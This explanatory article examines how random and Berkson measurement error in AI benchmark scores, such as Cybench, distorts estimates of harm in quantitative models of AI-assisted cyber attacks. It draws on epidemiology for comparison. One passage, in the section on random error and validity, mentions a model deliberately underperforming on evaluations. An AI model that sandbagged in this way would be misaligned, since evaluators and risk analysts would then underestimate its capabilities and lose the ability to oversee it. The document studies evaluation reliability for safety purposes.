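# Measurement Error in AI Evaluation Scores and Its Effect on Estimates of Harm

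## From an evaluation score to an estimate of harm

Measurement error in AI evaluation is the difference between a model's score on one test and the average score it would get if evaluators could repeat the test without limit, over every question, prompt and run that the test is meant to represent. It matters in AI risk modelling because analysts use test scores to estimate quantities they can rarely observe directly, such as the chance that a criminal group breaks into a company's network with a model's help. An error in the score carries over into the estimate of harm in a way that depends on how the analyst uses the score.

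### Evaluations and scores

An evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks, called items, and grades each answer. Cybench is a benchmark (a standard, reusable set of items) for hacking skill. Its 40 items are "capture the flag" exercises of the kind used in security competitions, in which the model attacks a deliberately vulnerable system and succeeds if it finds a hidden string of text. The score is the share of items solved, so a model that solves 20 of the 40 scores 50%.

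Evaluators make several choices that can affect the grade an item receives. They write a prompt, the instructions that reach the model along with the item. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token (a word or a fragment of one). They place the model in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, controls how much earlier text it can see, allows or forbids retries, and does the scoring. When an answer can't be matched against a stored one, as with an essay or a piece of advice, a person or a second language model (called a judge) has to grade it. Each pass through the items is called a run. At temperatures above zero, the model can fail an item in one run and pass it in the next, even with every setting unchanged.

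Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, opens with an imagined case in which a team ranks ten models on a reasoning benchmark. A colleague repeats the exercise the next day, and the top two models swap places while the fourth climbs to second. The only differences between the two runs are slight changes in the prompt template, the random seed and the group of graders.

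### Harm parameters

A harm parameter is a real-world quantity in a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks from four harm parameters: how many actors attempt the attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. One model covers a ransomware attack in which a moderately skilled group breaks into a small company through an internet-facing program, locks the company's data and threatens to publish a stolen copy.

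To estimate the probability that the attack succeeds, the analysts split it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities, estimating each one on the assumption that the step before it worked.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Expected losses are then $20 million a year. If help from an AI model raises the chance of completing one step from 50% to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall chance of success rises from 5% to 6%, and expected losses rise by a fifth, to $24 million a year. The analyst therefore has to explain where the 60% came from.

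An estimate of harm from AI usually comes, directly or indirectly, from a benchmark score. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on actual harm traceable to AI are scarce. Trials with human subjects give richer evidence, but they are expensive, and their findings apply to one model that is soon out of date. Benchmarks are cheap, and evaluators can run them on every new release.

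Y stands for a harm parameter. The harm curve gives the expected value of Y at each level of a model's capability. An analyst who knew both the curve and the model's capability could read off the expected value of Y, but evaluations measure capability with error.

### True capability, and what counts as error

True capability, X, is the score a model would average over all the items, prompts and runs that the evaluators mean their test to represent. The observed score, W, is what one evaluation returned. Measurement error, U, is the difference, so that

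W = X + U.

Evaluators cannot observe X, so they cannot observe U either. They can still estimate how large U is likely to be if they make an assumption about where the items came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. People don't actually build benchmarks this way. Nobody picked Cybench's tasks at random from a list of all possible hacking tasks, for example. But the assumption lets evaluators use standard sampling theory to calculate how far the sample's average tends to fall from the population's average.

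That theory uses two terms, variance and standard error. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean, which measures how spread out they are. The standard error of a score is the typical size of U, in the same units as the score, across many repeats of the whole evaluation with new items and new runs. For a test that marks each item right or wrong, the estimated standard error is √(W(1 − W)/n), where n is the number of items. A model that solves 20 of 40 tasks has an estimated standard error of 7.9 percentage points. About 95% of repeated evaluations should land within two standard errors of X, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true capability from about 35% to 65%.

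Two kinds of luck make up this error. Item noise comes from the draw of tasks, since another 40 might have included more of those the model finds easy. Run noise comes from chance in the model's own answers to the tasks it got. Miller shows that the two variances add:

variance of W = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n.

He considers a case where the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population of tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance within a task is 1/6. With these variances, the standard error on a 40-task test is again 7.9 points.

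So far X has meant performance on all tasks of a certain kind, but evaluators can also define it more narrowly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all potential items similar to those. If X is benchmark accuracy, the draw of items causes no error, because no other items count. Only run noise remains, and evaluators can make it as small as they like by repeating each task enough times. The standard errors for Miller's evenly spread case, on a 40-task test, are as follows.

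| What X averages over | One run per task | 100 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 40 tasks only | 6.5 points | 0.6 points |
| All tasks of this kind | 7.9 points | 4.6 points |

With 100 runs per task, the error on the same score from the same data is seven times larger under one definition of X than under the other. Both figures are correct, but they measure uncertainty about different things, and a reader who sees only "50%, plus or minus" some margin cannot tell which one the evaluators reported. NIST's *New Report*, the post that announced the publication, points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

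How to treat the quirks of a prompt template also depends on the definition of X. They are part of the capability if X means performance under that exact template, but they belong to U if X means performance under any sensible wording. In the second case, evaluators who tried only one template cannot know how large the quirks' effect is.

Temperature is a less obvious case. Lowering it reduces run noise, but Miller advises against doing so for that purpose because it can also change X, the quantity being measured. In his example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At the ordinary temperature, its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the run noise is gone because the model always gives its likelier answer. That answer is right on three quarters of the questions, so the average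 score rises to 75%.

Generalized accuracy is the natural choice for a risk analyst, because the server a ransomware group targets appears in no benchmark and performance on the fixed items matters little in itself. The right population of prompts is harder to choose. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so performance under the better prompts may be more informative about harm than performance under the average one. Attackers also use their own harness. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) ask experimenters to specify in advance the conditions most likely to amplify harmful use, including access to tools, additional computing power, further training of the model on the task, and practice by the user. Each of these choices changes what counts as capability and what counts as error, so U is undefined until the analyst states the population.

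### Two ways a score enters a risk model

Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a curve in which benchmark scores are the predictors and Y is what they call harmful capability uplift. To measure uplift, they use trials in which people attempt a safe stand-in for a harmful task, some with a model's help and some without, and divide the assisted group's performance by the unassisted group's. A trial can take months, and new models arrive much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore use trial results for older models to regress uplift on benchmark scores, then forecast a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would still run human trials for spot checks and when a forecast exceeds a preset limit.

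Regression here means drawing the line that best fits a cloud of points. Each model contributes one point, with its score on the horizontal axis and its measured uplift on the vertical one, and the usual method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope, β, is the change in Y that goes with one more point of capability. With a slope of 0.05, a model that is 20 points more capable would have an uplift ratio higher by 1. (The proposal allows several benchmarks at once, each with its own coefficient, but one is enough to show the problem.)

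The analyst wants the line that relates Y to X but has only W to fit it with. Error in each score shifts that model's point left or right of its true position, which changes the fitted line. Random noise in the scores tends to make the line too flat. The fitted line would therefore give the wrong estimate of Y even for a new model whose true capability the analyst knew exactly.

An elicited curve is built from experts' estimates, and a model's score is used only afterwards. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask specialists to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate the harm parameter if attackers had that model. They then interpolate between the estimates to draw the curve. To assess a particular model, the analyst finds its level on the benchmark and reads the harm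 parameter off the curve at that point.

The experts produced this curve by answering questions about a hypothetical capability, X, rather than from models' test scores. Their answers may be poor for many reasons, but noise in W is not one of them. The noise causes errors when an analyst uses a model's score to read an estimate off the curve. Suppose the curve is a straight line on which the chance of a successful attack rises from 5% at a capability of 30 points to 15% at 70 points. A model with a true capability of 50 should get an estimate of 10%. If a lucky evaluation gives it 58, the analyst reads 12% and overstates the number of successful attacks by a fifth. A score 8 points too low would produce an equally large underestimate. Where the curve bends, the overestimates and underestimates no longer balance.

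The cyber report by Murray and colleagues allows for this uncertainty. In its risk models, the analyst can either fix the benchmark result at one value or replace it with a distribution over several possible levels of capability. A fitted curve does not account for the uncertainty by default, because ordinary regression treats every score on the horizontal axis as exact.

### Random error and validity

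U here is random error, the part of a score that would change if evaluators repeated the test and that averages out over enough repetitions. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses a thermometer to distinguish it from other faults. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is wrong but reliable, because its error is always the same, whereas one that jumps about between readings is unreliable. An AI evaluation can also have a constant error, for instance when evaluators do too little to draw out what a model can do, or when the model deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues grant in the methodology paper that their estimates assume accurate evaluations, and they expect that the chance of such underestimation would outweigh every other parameter if their model included it explicitly.

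Validity is a separate question of whether X is the right ability to measure. The cyber report uses Cybench and a second benchmark of real software vulnerabilities for all its harm parameters, including those for steps that depend on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The report lists this as a limitation. Vaccaro and colleagues face the same difficulty with their safe stand-in tasks. They suggest first showing that a stand-in can predict performance on other, similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in data not used to fit the prediction.

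More data reduces random error but does not improve validity. A thousand runs on a thousand capture-the-flag tasks would let an analyst estimate a model's score X to within a fraction of a point, but the analyst would learn nothing about how well the model writes phishing emails.

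## Theory: why random noise in scores flattens the estimated link to harm

Random error in test scores flattens a fitted harm curve, and a short formula gives the amount. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect in 1904, in "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things". It became known as attenuation, though medical statisticians call it regression dilution. Spearman worked on correlations, and noise in either variable weakens a correlation. A risk analyst usually needs the slope of a line instead, and only noise in the predictor flattens a slope.

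### The derivation

Suppose the harm curve is a straight line,

Y = α + βX + ε,

where α is a constant and ε stands for everything other than capability that moves Y, including error in measuring the harm itself. The derivation takes W = X + U, as before, and assumes that X, U and ε are all unrelated to one another.

The usual method of fitting a line gives the slope

cov(W, Y) / var(W).

The covariance, cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they are unrelated. Writing out W and Y in the numerator gives

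cov(X + U, α + βX + ε) = β var(X) + β cov(U, X) + cov(X, ε) + cov(U, ε).

The last three terms are zero by assumption, which leaves β var(X). In the denominator, the variances of unrelated quantities add, so var(W) = var(X) + var(U). As the number of models grows, the fitted slope therefore tends to

β × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ.

The factor λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between models. The noise appears only in the denominator because it spreads the points horizontally without moving them up or down.

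As a running example, take a large group of models whose true scores have a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 5. An attack succeeds 40% of the time with help from a model at the mean, and each further point of capability adds 0.8 percentage points. Then λ = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, and the fitted slope tends to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. (It is a coincidence that λ and β are equal here.)

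The fitted line crosses the true line at the mean and diverges from it on either side, understating the harm from the strongest models and overstating the harm from the weakest. For a model whose true capability is 80, the real chance of success is 64%, but the fitted line gives 59.2%. For a model whose true capability is 20, the real chance is 16%, but the fitted line gives 20.8%.

We can get the same result by looking at the models that scored 70. True capabilities cluster around 50, so more models have a true capability of 65 than 75, and most of the models that scored 70 did so because noise raised their scores. If capability and noise both follow bell curves, the average true capability of these models is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66. Their average chance of success is then 52.8%, which is the fitted line's value at 70.

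### What λ depends on

Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, works through the same formula for astronomers, who estimate the properties of stars from noisy spectra. The slope shrinks by 1% when the noise is a tenth as large as the true spread, by 10% when it is a third as large, and by half when the two are equal.

Because only this ratio matters, λ depends on both the test and the group of models. A 40-task test such as Cybench has a standard error of about 7.9 points. If the analyst's models range from very weak to very strong, with a standard deviation of 25 points, λ is roughly 0.91 and the dilution is mild. If they are all recent models of similar ability, with a standard deviation of 10, λ falls to about 0.62, even though the test and its noise are the same.

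The formula changes if U is related to X, as happens when a test is noisier, or inflates scores more, for some models than for others. Under Berkson error, where the true value scatters around an assigned one, a straight line keeps its slope. By contrast, in the simulation of classical error in *Berkson Error* (2026), noise reduced a true slope of 0.8 to an estimated 0.553.

U must also be unrelated to the error in Y. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) describes a disputed medical case. The Intersalt study related blood pressure to daily sodium excretion, which varies a lot from day to day, and corrected the slope for that variation. Critics questioned whether the errors in the two measurements were independent. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, cov(U, ε) is positive and raises the fitted slope, possibly by more than dilution lowers it. Someone analyzing AI evaluations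 would face this problem if the same fault, such as a broken tool in the harness, lowered both a model's benchmark score and its performance in the human trial.

### More models, noisier outcomes and more flexible curves

Adding models cannot remove the bias, because the formula for λ does not include the number of models. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong slope. Suppose each model's success probability is estimated from about eleven attack attempts, which gives it a standard error of 15 points. With ten models, a typical 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.42 to 1.70, which contains the true value of 0.8 but is too wide to be much use. With 100 models, the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.92, and with 1,000 it runs from 0.55 to 0.73, which excludes the true value.

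Noise in Y, the measured harm, makes the estimated slope less precise but does not flatten it, because the errors cancel on average at any given score. Doubling the error in the trials to 30 points would widen the interval for 100 models to between 0.10 and 1.18, but its centre would stay at 0.64. Adding more models would narrow the interval. But as Ting points out, better outcome data cannot correct a slope that noise in the predictor has flattened.

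Less noisy scores can reduce the flattening. Halving the noise from 5 points to 2.5 would raise λ from 0.8 to 0.94. If the noise comes from the draw of items and runs, halving it takes four times as many items.

Fitting a more flexible curve doesn't prevent the flattening either. Ting trained a small neural network on 1,000 points from the line y = 2x, after adding noise to the x values. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true x values, the network's predictions covered only about half the range they should have, just as the formula for a straight line implies. Penalising large weights in the network, a standard guard against fitting noise, made no difference.

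When the true relationship is not a straight line, no single factor describes how noise distorts it, but noise tends to smooth out sharp features. Suppose that, with the same models and noise as in the running example, the chance of a successful attack jumps from 10% to 70% once a model's true capability passes 60. The average chance of success would be about 11% among models that score 50, 30% among those that score 60, and 65% among those that score 70. An analyst would see a gradual rise over 20 points or more and could easily miss the threshold.

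If capability has no effect on harm, β is zero and so is λβ. Berglund notes that a test of whether the slope is zero therefore needs no correction for dilution, although noise makes the test less likely to detect a real slope.

### Blood pressure and stroke

Medical researchers faced this problem on a large scale. A person's blood pressure varies from day to day, and disease risk depends mostly on its long-term average, which epidemiologists call the "usual" level. In this case, X is the usual blood pressure and W is a single reading at the start of a study.

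MacMahon, Peto and colleagues (1990), in *Blood pressure, stroke, and coronary heart disease*, combined nine studies that followed 420,000 people for an average of ten years and recorded 843 strokes and 4,856 cases of coronary heart disease. To correct the slope relating blood pressure to disease, the researchers used repeat readings to estimate how much of the variation in first readings was temporary. The method sorts people into groups by their first reading, then compares the groups' averages at a later reading. The top group's average falls and the bottom group's rises, because the luck that helped put people at the extremes does not recur. If the two averages were 30 units apart at first and 20 units apart later, the corrected slope is 1.5 times as steep.

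The corrected associations were about 60% stronger than the uncorrected ones, which corresponds to a λ of a little over 0.6. After correction, a lasting difference of 10 mm Hg in diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) was associated with at least 56% less stroke. Without the correction, the figure would be about 40%, calculated on the logarithmic scale that such studies use. The studies had 420,000 participants, but without the repeat readings, their size would only have made the underestimate more precise.

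The size of the correction varies between measurements. *Impact of common cardio-metabolic risk factors on fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular disease*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, applied the same method to ten groups of patients and got correction factors of 1.10 for body mass index, 1.50 for systolic blood pressure (the upper number) and 1.75 for total cholesterol. Body mass index changes slowly and scales are accurate, so a single measurement is nearly enough. There is no reason to expect one factor to suit every AI benchmark either.

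Repeat measurements don't have to cover everyone. *Blood Pressure and Risk of Subarachnoid Hemorrhage in China* analysed almost 490,000 people but took repeat readings only from random samples of them. Each repeat does have to vary everything the analyst counts as a source of error. For generalized accuracy, that includes the choice of test items, so the repeat needs a new draw of items.

### When the flattened line gives the right forecast

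Dilution biases the estimate of β, but it does not always bias a forecast. In the running example, 59.2% is too low for a model whose true capability is 80, but it is the right forecast for a new model that scores 80, if that model comes from the same population as the others and evaluators tested it in the same way. The new model's score probably reflects some good luck, so its expected true capability is 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74, which corresponds to 59.2% on the true harm curve. An analyst who corrected the slope to 0.8 and then entered the raw score of 80 would get 64%, which is too high.

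The regression of Y on W estimates the harm we should expect from a model with a given measured score, and that estimate should include the flattening. The uplift forecasts that Vaccaro and colleagues propose are estimates of this kind, so flattening alone is no objection to their plan.

The forecast becomes wrong when the new models differ from the old ones. For a score of 80, the fitted line gives 59.2% in every case below, and the last column shows the correct forecast.

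| The new model comes from | Expected true capability | Expected chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The same population, tested the same way | 74.0 | 59.2% |
| A later generation with a mean of 70 | 78.0 | 62.4% |
| A group with the same mean but twice the spread | 78.2 | 62.6% |
| A group with the same mean but half the spread | 65.0 | 52.0% |
| The same population, tested with almost no noise | 80.0 | 64.0% |

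The most worrying case for AI is a later generation, because analysts would fit the line to older models and apply it to newer, usually stronger ones. A score of 80 is closer to the average in a population that averages 70 than in one that averages 50, so less of it is likely to be luck. The old line would then underestimate the harm from the newer models.

Better testing causes a similar problem. Evaluators may well test a new flagship model more thoroughly than they tested the dozens of older models used to fit the curve. Its score is then less noisy than theirs, so the curve is too flat for it. The reverse happens with the UKPDS Risk Engine, which calculates the risk of heart disease for people with type 2 diabetes. The trial behind it averaged six blood pressure readings per patient, but a clinic usually takes only one, which is noisier than the average.

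Answering causal questions requires β itself. Suppose a developer removes material about hacking from a model's training data, which lowers its true capability from 70 to 50. On the true harm curve, the chance of a successful attack falls by 16 percentage points, from 56% to 40%. The fitted slope predicts a fall of only 12.8 points, so a decision-maker who relied on it would underestimate the benefit by a fifth. Even the corrected slope equals the causal effect only if nothing else that affects harm varies with capability. If the developers of the strongest models also have the strictest safeguards, for example, cov(X, ε) is negative and the corrected slope is too low for a reason unrelated to noise.

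### Adding a second predictor

An analyst might add a model's release date to the regression because attackers may get better at using AI over time, regardless of what the models can do. Adding the date makes dilution much worse, because it is known exactly and newer models tend to be more capable.

Suppose the release date has no effect on harm of its own, but has a correlation of 0.9 with true capability. Once the regression holds the date fixed, only the differences in capability among models of the same age are left to estimate the capability coefficient. The date accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance of X, so of the original 100 units of variance only 19 remain. The noise still contributes its 25. With ρ for the correlation, the capability coefficient tends to

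β × (1 − ρ²) var(X) / ((1 − ρ²) var(X) + var(U)),

which here is β × 19/44, or 0.43 of its true size. The estimated effect of capability drops from 0.8 percentage points per score point to 0.35.

The regression attributes the missing part of capability's effect to the release date. In the running example, a model released one standard deviation later than average appears to add 4.1 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack, beyond the effect of its capability, when the true figure is zero. The next table gives results for other correlations.

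| Correlation of date with true capability | Share of the capability coefficient that remains | False effect of the date, in percentage points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 5.5 |

Adding more models to the dataset makes this mistake harder to spot. The false effect stays the same size while its standard error shrinks, so it eventually becomes statistically significant. The analyst could then conclude that harm rises with time almost regardless of what models can do, and that limiting dangerous capabilities would achieve little.

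With two noisy predictors, one coefficient can even be too large. Suppose a regression uses two benchmarks, one for finding software flaws and one for exploiting them. The true capabilities each have a standard deviation of 10, their correlation is 0.9, and each point of either adds 0.4 percentage points of harm. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 points on the first benchmark and 10 on the second, which has fewer items. If the errors are independent, the coefficients tend to 0.49 and 0.16. The first skill looks three times as important as the second, and its estimated effect is higher than the true one, only because its benchmark has more items. Berglund argues similarly that researchers have to correct for dilution before they rank medical risk factors whose measurements are not equally reliable.

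### Significant slopes from few models

The formula for λ describes the average result in large samples. An analyst may have human-trial results for only about ten models, and the slope from one sample that small can be far from the average in either direction. Another problem arises if researchers mainly report statistically significant slopes, meaning slopes so steep that chance would produce them less than 5% of the time if the true slope were zero.

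Loken and Gelman (2017) argued in *Measurement error and the replication crisis* that measurement error does not always reduce estimated effects. In small, noisy studies, only large estimates reach significance, so significant estimates tend to be too large. In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) warned against assuming that an effect must be especially strong because it shows up despite the noise. He said a significant result from a very noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate and may even have the wrong sign.

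Schimmack (2023) disputes their simulation in *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis*. The simulation drew samples of 50 from two variables with a true correlation of about 0.15, then added noise to both so that each had a reliability of 0.8. Schimmack reran it 10,000 times. Among the samples in which the noisy data gave a significant correlation, the noisy estimate was larger than the noise-free one 59% of the time. He objects that this comparison is unfair because only the noisy estimate had to be significant. He then simulated two laboratories that each published only their significant results, one using measures with a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. The laboratory with the more reliable measures had the larger correlation in 51% of comparisons, so the noisier measures no longer tended to give larger estimates.

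Schimmack has been arguing with Gelman in public, but his objection looks right for correlations. For the raw slope of a line, his own results support part of Gelman's original claim. When he added noise to the outcome, the estimates centred on the true slope but varied more. When the clean and noisy data both gave significant results, the noisy data gave the steeper slope 90% of the time.

The slope of a harm curve is a raw slope, estimated with noise in both the outcome and the predictor. In the running example, with ten models and trials that have a standard error of 15 points, a slope typically has to reach about 1.06 to be significant. This is well above both the true value of 0.8 and the diluted average of 0.64, so significant slopes tend to exaggerate the true one. Perfect scores would not help, since the threshold would be about 1.15. The exaggeration comes from reporting only significant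 results when there are few models and the trials are noisy.

An analyst therefore shouldn't scale up a published slope from a handful of models on the assumption that dilution must have shrunk it. A slope of 1.1 from such a sample is already more than a third too steep, and dividing it by λ would raise it to 1.4.

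## Theory: Berkson error, and which study designs produce it

Classical error arises when someone measures a quantity that already has a value, such as a patient's blood pressure or a model's capability. In "Are There Two Regressions?" (1950), Joseph Berkson pointed out that when the researcher sets the quantity instead, error in the controlled value does not bias the fitted line, even if the analyst ignores the error.

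*Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018) gives Berkson's own example, the volume of a preparation pipetted into a test tube. If a technician aims for and records 10 ml each time, one tube might hold 9.8 ml and another 10.3 ml. The recorded value stays the same while the true values scatter around it. *Ratios* (2007) distinguishes Berkson error from classical error by how the true value correlates with the error. A tube with 0.3 ml too much has a recording error of −0.3 ml, so the true volume and the error are perfectly negatively correlated, whereas under classical error they are unrelated.

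### Why a straight line keeps its slope

Let W be the assigned value and X the true one, so that

X = W + U,

where U averages zero and is independent of W. (U is now the true value minus the recorded one, the reverse of its earlier sign.) The equation looks like a rearrangement of the classical one, but there U was independent of X.

Putting W + U in place of X in the harm line gives

Y = α + β(W + U) + ε = α + βW + (βU + ε).

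If ε is unrelated to W, so is everything in the last bracket. The covariance of W and Y is therefore β var(W), and dividing by var(W) gives a slope of β. Stram, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, reach the same result by averaging. If the average true value at each W is W, then the average outcome at each W is α + βW.

Berkson error does scatter the points more widely around the line, adding β² var(U) to the variance. In the running example, β is 0.8 percentage points of attack success per score point. If true capabilities vary around their assigned values with a standard deviation of 10 points, this adds an error with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points to the outcomes. If the outcomes already had a random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the total becomes √(15² + 8²) = 17, and confidence intervals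 for the slope widen by 13%.

| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | W = X + U | X = W + U |
| U is independent of | the true value, X | the assigned value, W |
| Larger variance | W | X |
| Slope of a straight line | shrinks to λβ | stays at β |
| Extra variance around the fitted line | λβ² var(U) | β² var(U) |

### Curves that bend

*Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) warns that analysts cannot neglect Berkson error when the true relationship is not a straight line. Suppose the expected loss from an attack is a × exp(bX), where X is capability and b is 0.05 per point, so that losses double about every 14 points. Two attackers use a model with an assigned score of 50, but the first gets 10 points more out of it and the second gets 10 points less. The first causes 65% more loss than an attacker at exactly 50, and the second causes 39% less. Their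 average loss is 13% higher than the loss at 50.

If U follows a bell curve, the average loss at an assigned score W is

a × exp(bW) × exp(b² var(U) / 2).

With b = 0.05 and a spread of 10 points, the last factor is exp(0.125), or 1.13. At a spread of 20 points it is 1.65. The growth rate b does not change, so an analyst who fits an exponential curve to outcome data will estimate b correctly. At a spread of 10 points, the fitted curve will be 13% above the true one and will correctly predict average losses among users of a model with a given published score. An analyst who instead reads the true curve at the published score will underestimate those losses.

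Probabilities can't grow exponentially for long, so analysts often use an S-shaped curve for them. The probit curve is Φ(a + bX), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Imagine that an attack succeeds when a random obstacle Z, drawn from that bell curve, is smaller than a + bX. Substituting W + U for X, the attack succeeds when Z − bU is smaller than a + bW. The left side has a variance of 1 + b² var(U) instead of 1, and rescaling it gives

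Φ((a + bW) / √(1 + b² var(U))).

The slope therefore shrinks by a factor of 1/√(1 + b² var(U)). If b = 0.1 and U has a standard deviation of 10 points, the factor is 0.71. If the true curve also passes through 50% at a capability of 50, users of a model that scores 70 have an average success rate of 92%, whereas the true curve gives 98%. For users of a model that scores 30, the average is 7.9% instead of 2.3%. The error matters more at low scores because a few attackers get far more out of a weak model than its score suggests, which more than triples the average.

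The logistic curve has a similar shape. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) notes that logistic regression estimates are only approximately correct under Berkson error. Stram and colleagues are less concerned about mildly curved models, including logistic ones, provided the effects are not very strong.

In the early 1990s, Richard Kerber and colleagues studied thyroid tumours in people exposed as children to fallout from the Nevada bomb tests of the 1950s. They estimated each dose from the milk a child drank, the radioactive iodine on the ground, and models of how iodine travels from milk to the thyroid. In their course notes on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) treat the errors as Berkson error in the logarithm of the dose. Allowing for the error lowered the estimated effect of radiation. Carroll and Ruppert call this "very strange", but the exponential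 formula predicts a change in that direction. Dose is the exponential of log dose, so people assigned a given log dose received, on average, a higher dose than the one assigned. An analysis that ignores the error attributes their tumours to too little radiation and so overestimates its effect.

### Percentiles and predicted outcomes

Freedman disputes the common belief that Berkson error causes no bias, and gives two counterexamples that don't depend on a curved relationship. One is that assigned values understate the spread of true values. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of attackers have a capability above 70, and the published scores of the models they use average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Calculated from the scores alone, the share is 2.3%. If attackers' true capabilities also vary around those scores with a standard deviation of 10, the share is 7.9%. In OPEN, a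 validation study of how people report their diets, Freedman found that true potassium intakes were about twice as spread out, on a logarithmic scale, as the values from a prediction equation.

The other case is Berkson error in the outcome, which does flatten the regression line. It occurs when researchers use a regression's predictions in place of measured outcomes. Freedman compared potassium intake per calorie across education levels. With predicted intakes, the median for people with postgraduate education was 6% higher than for people whose education ended at high school. With an unbiased measure, the difference was 22%. Freedman's correction of the predicted intakes gave 30%, which is too high but closer than 6%.

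An AI analyst could make this mistake by forecasting uplift from benchmark scores and then regressing the forecasts on the computing power used to train each model. The fitted slope would be too flat, because the forecasts vary less than real uplift does.

### Which AI studies produce it

Carroll and Ruppert suggest asking how the researcher got the recorded value. If the researcher assigned a nominal value and could not have measured the individual directly, the error is Berkson. If the researcher measured the individual and a repeat measurement would give a different reading, the error is classical. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, think the two are relatively easy to tell apart in practice. Carroll and Ruppert are less confident, and AI data partly support their caution.

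Suppose an analyst collects records of attempted cyber attacks, notes which model each attacker used, and enters that model's published score as the predictor, W. Every user of the model gets the same W, but their prompts and harnesses differ. Here X is the score the model would average with an individual attacker's own prompts and harness. If the published score equals the average of X across the model's users, the error is Berkson. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) describes the same practice in occupational health, where researchers assign each worker the mean exposure of everyone in the same type of job.

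An expert question also fixes W when it asks specialists to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve. Asking it again would not change W. The specialists may still imagine models with somewhat different capabilities. If those capabilities average out at the stated level, the scatter around that level is Berkson error. When harm is linear in capability, this error only makes the specialists' answers vary more, but when harm is exponential in capability, it also raises the average answer.

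A study that regresses outcomes on the scores of several models, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose for uplift trials, has classical measurement error. Each model has a capability before anyone tests it, and a second evaluation of the same model would give a different score.

Berkson concluded that the bias remains when researchers sample an existing population at preassigned values of a measured variable. An analyst would do this by selecting models that scored 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 to cover the range evenly. If a model is picked because it scored 70, part of that score is probably still due to luck. To get a Berkson design, the experimenter would have to control the help people receive. For example, a trial could send a set share of each participant's requests to a strong model and the rest to a weak one. If the share were set at 30%, the strong model would by chance get 25% of some participants'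 requests and 35% of others', so the true shares would scatter around the assigned one.

Prompt sensitivity can produce either classical or Berkson error. Suppose a model's score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points across sensible prompts. If the laboratory tests each model with one randomly drawn prompt, that variation enters W. This is classical error, and in the running example it reduces the slope from 0.8 to 0.64. If the laboratory instead averages over hundreds of prompts and each attacker writes only one, the published score is accurate, the variation enters X as Berkson error, and the slope stays at 0.8. The prompts and their 5-point spread are the same in both cases, so a risk analyst can't tell from the standard deviation alone whether the slope needs correcting.

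### Both kinds of error at once

A realistic dataset of attacks would usually contain both. The laboratory tries a limited number of prompts and items, and attackers use set-ups of their own. Let C be a model's average capability across all its users. The published score and an individual attacker's capability both scatter around C:

W = C + U_lab

X = C + U_user

If C, the two errors and ε are all unrelated to one another, the covariance of W with Y is

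cov(C + U_lab, α + βC + βU_user + ε) = β var(C),

and the fitted slope tends to

β × var(C) / (var(C) + var(U_lab)).

The variation between users no longer affects the slope, so only the laboratory's error flattens the line. Radiation researchers also use models of this kind. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* simulates doses in which the true and recorded doses both vary around a shared central value, but its errors multiply the dose instead of adding to it.

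In the next table, C has a standard deviation of 10 points and the true slope is 0.8.

| Spread of laboratory error | Spread between users | Fitted slope | Extra scatter around the line, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
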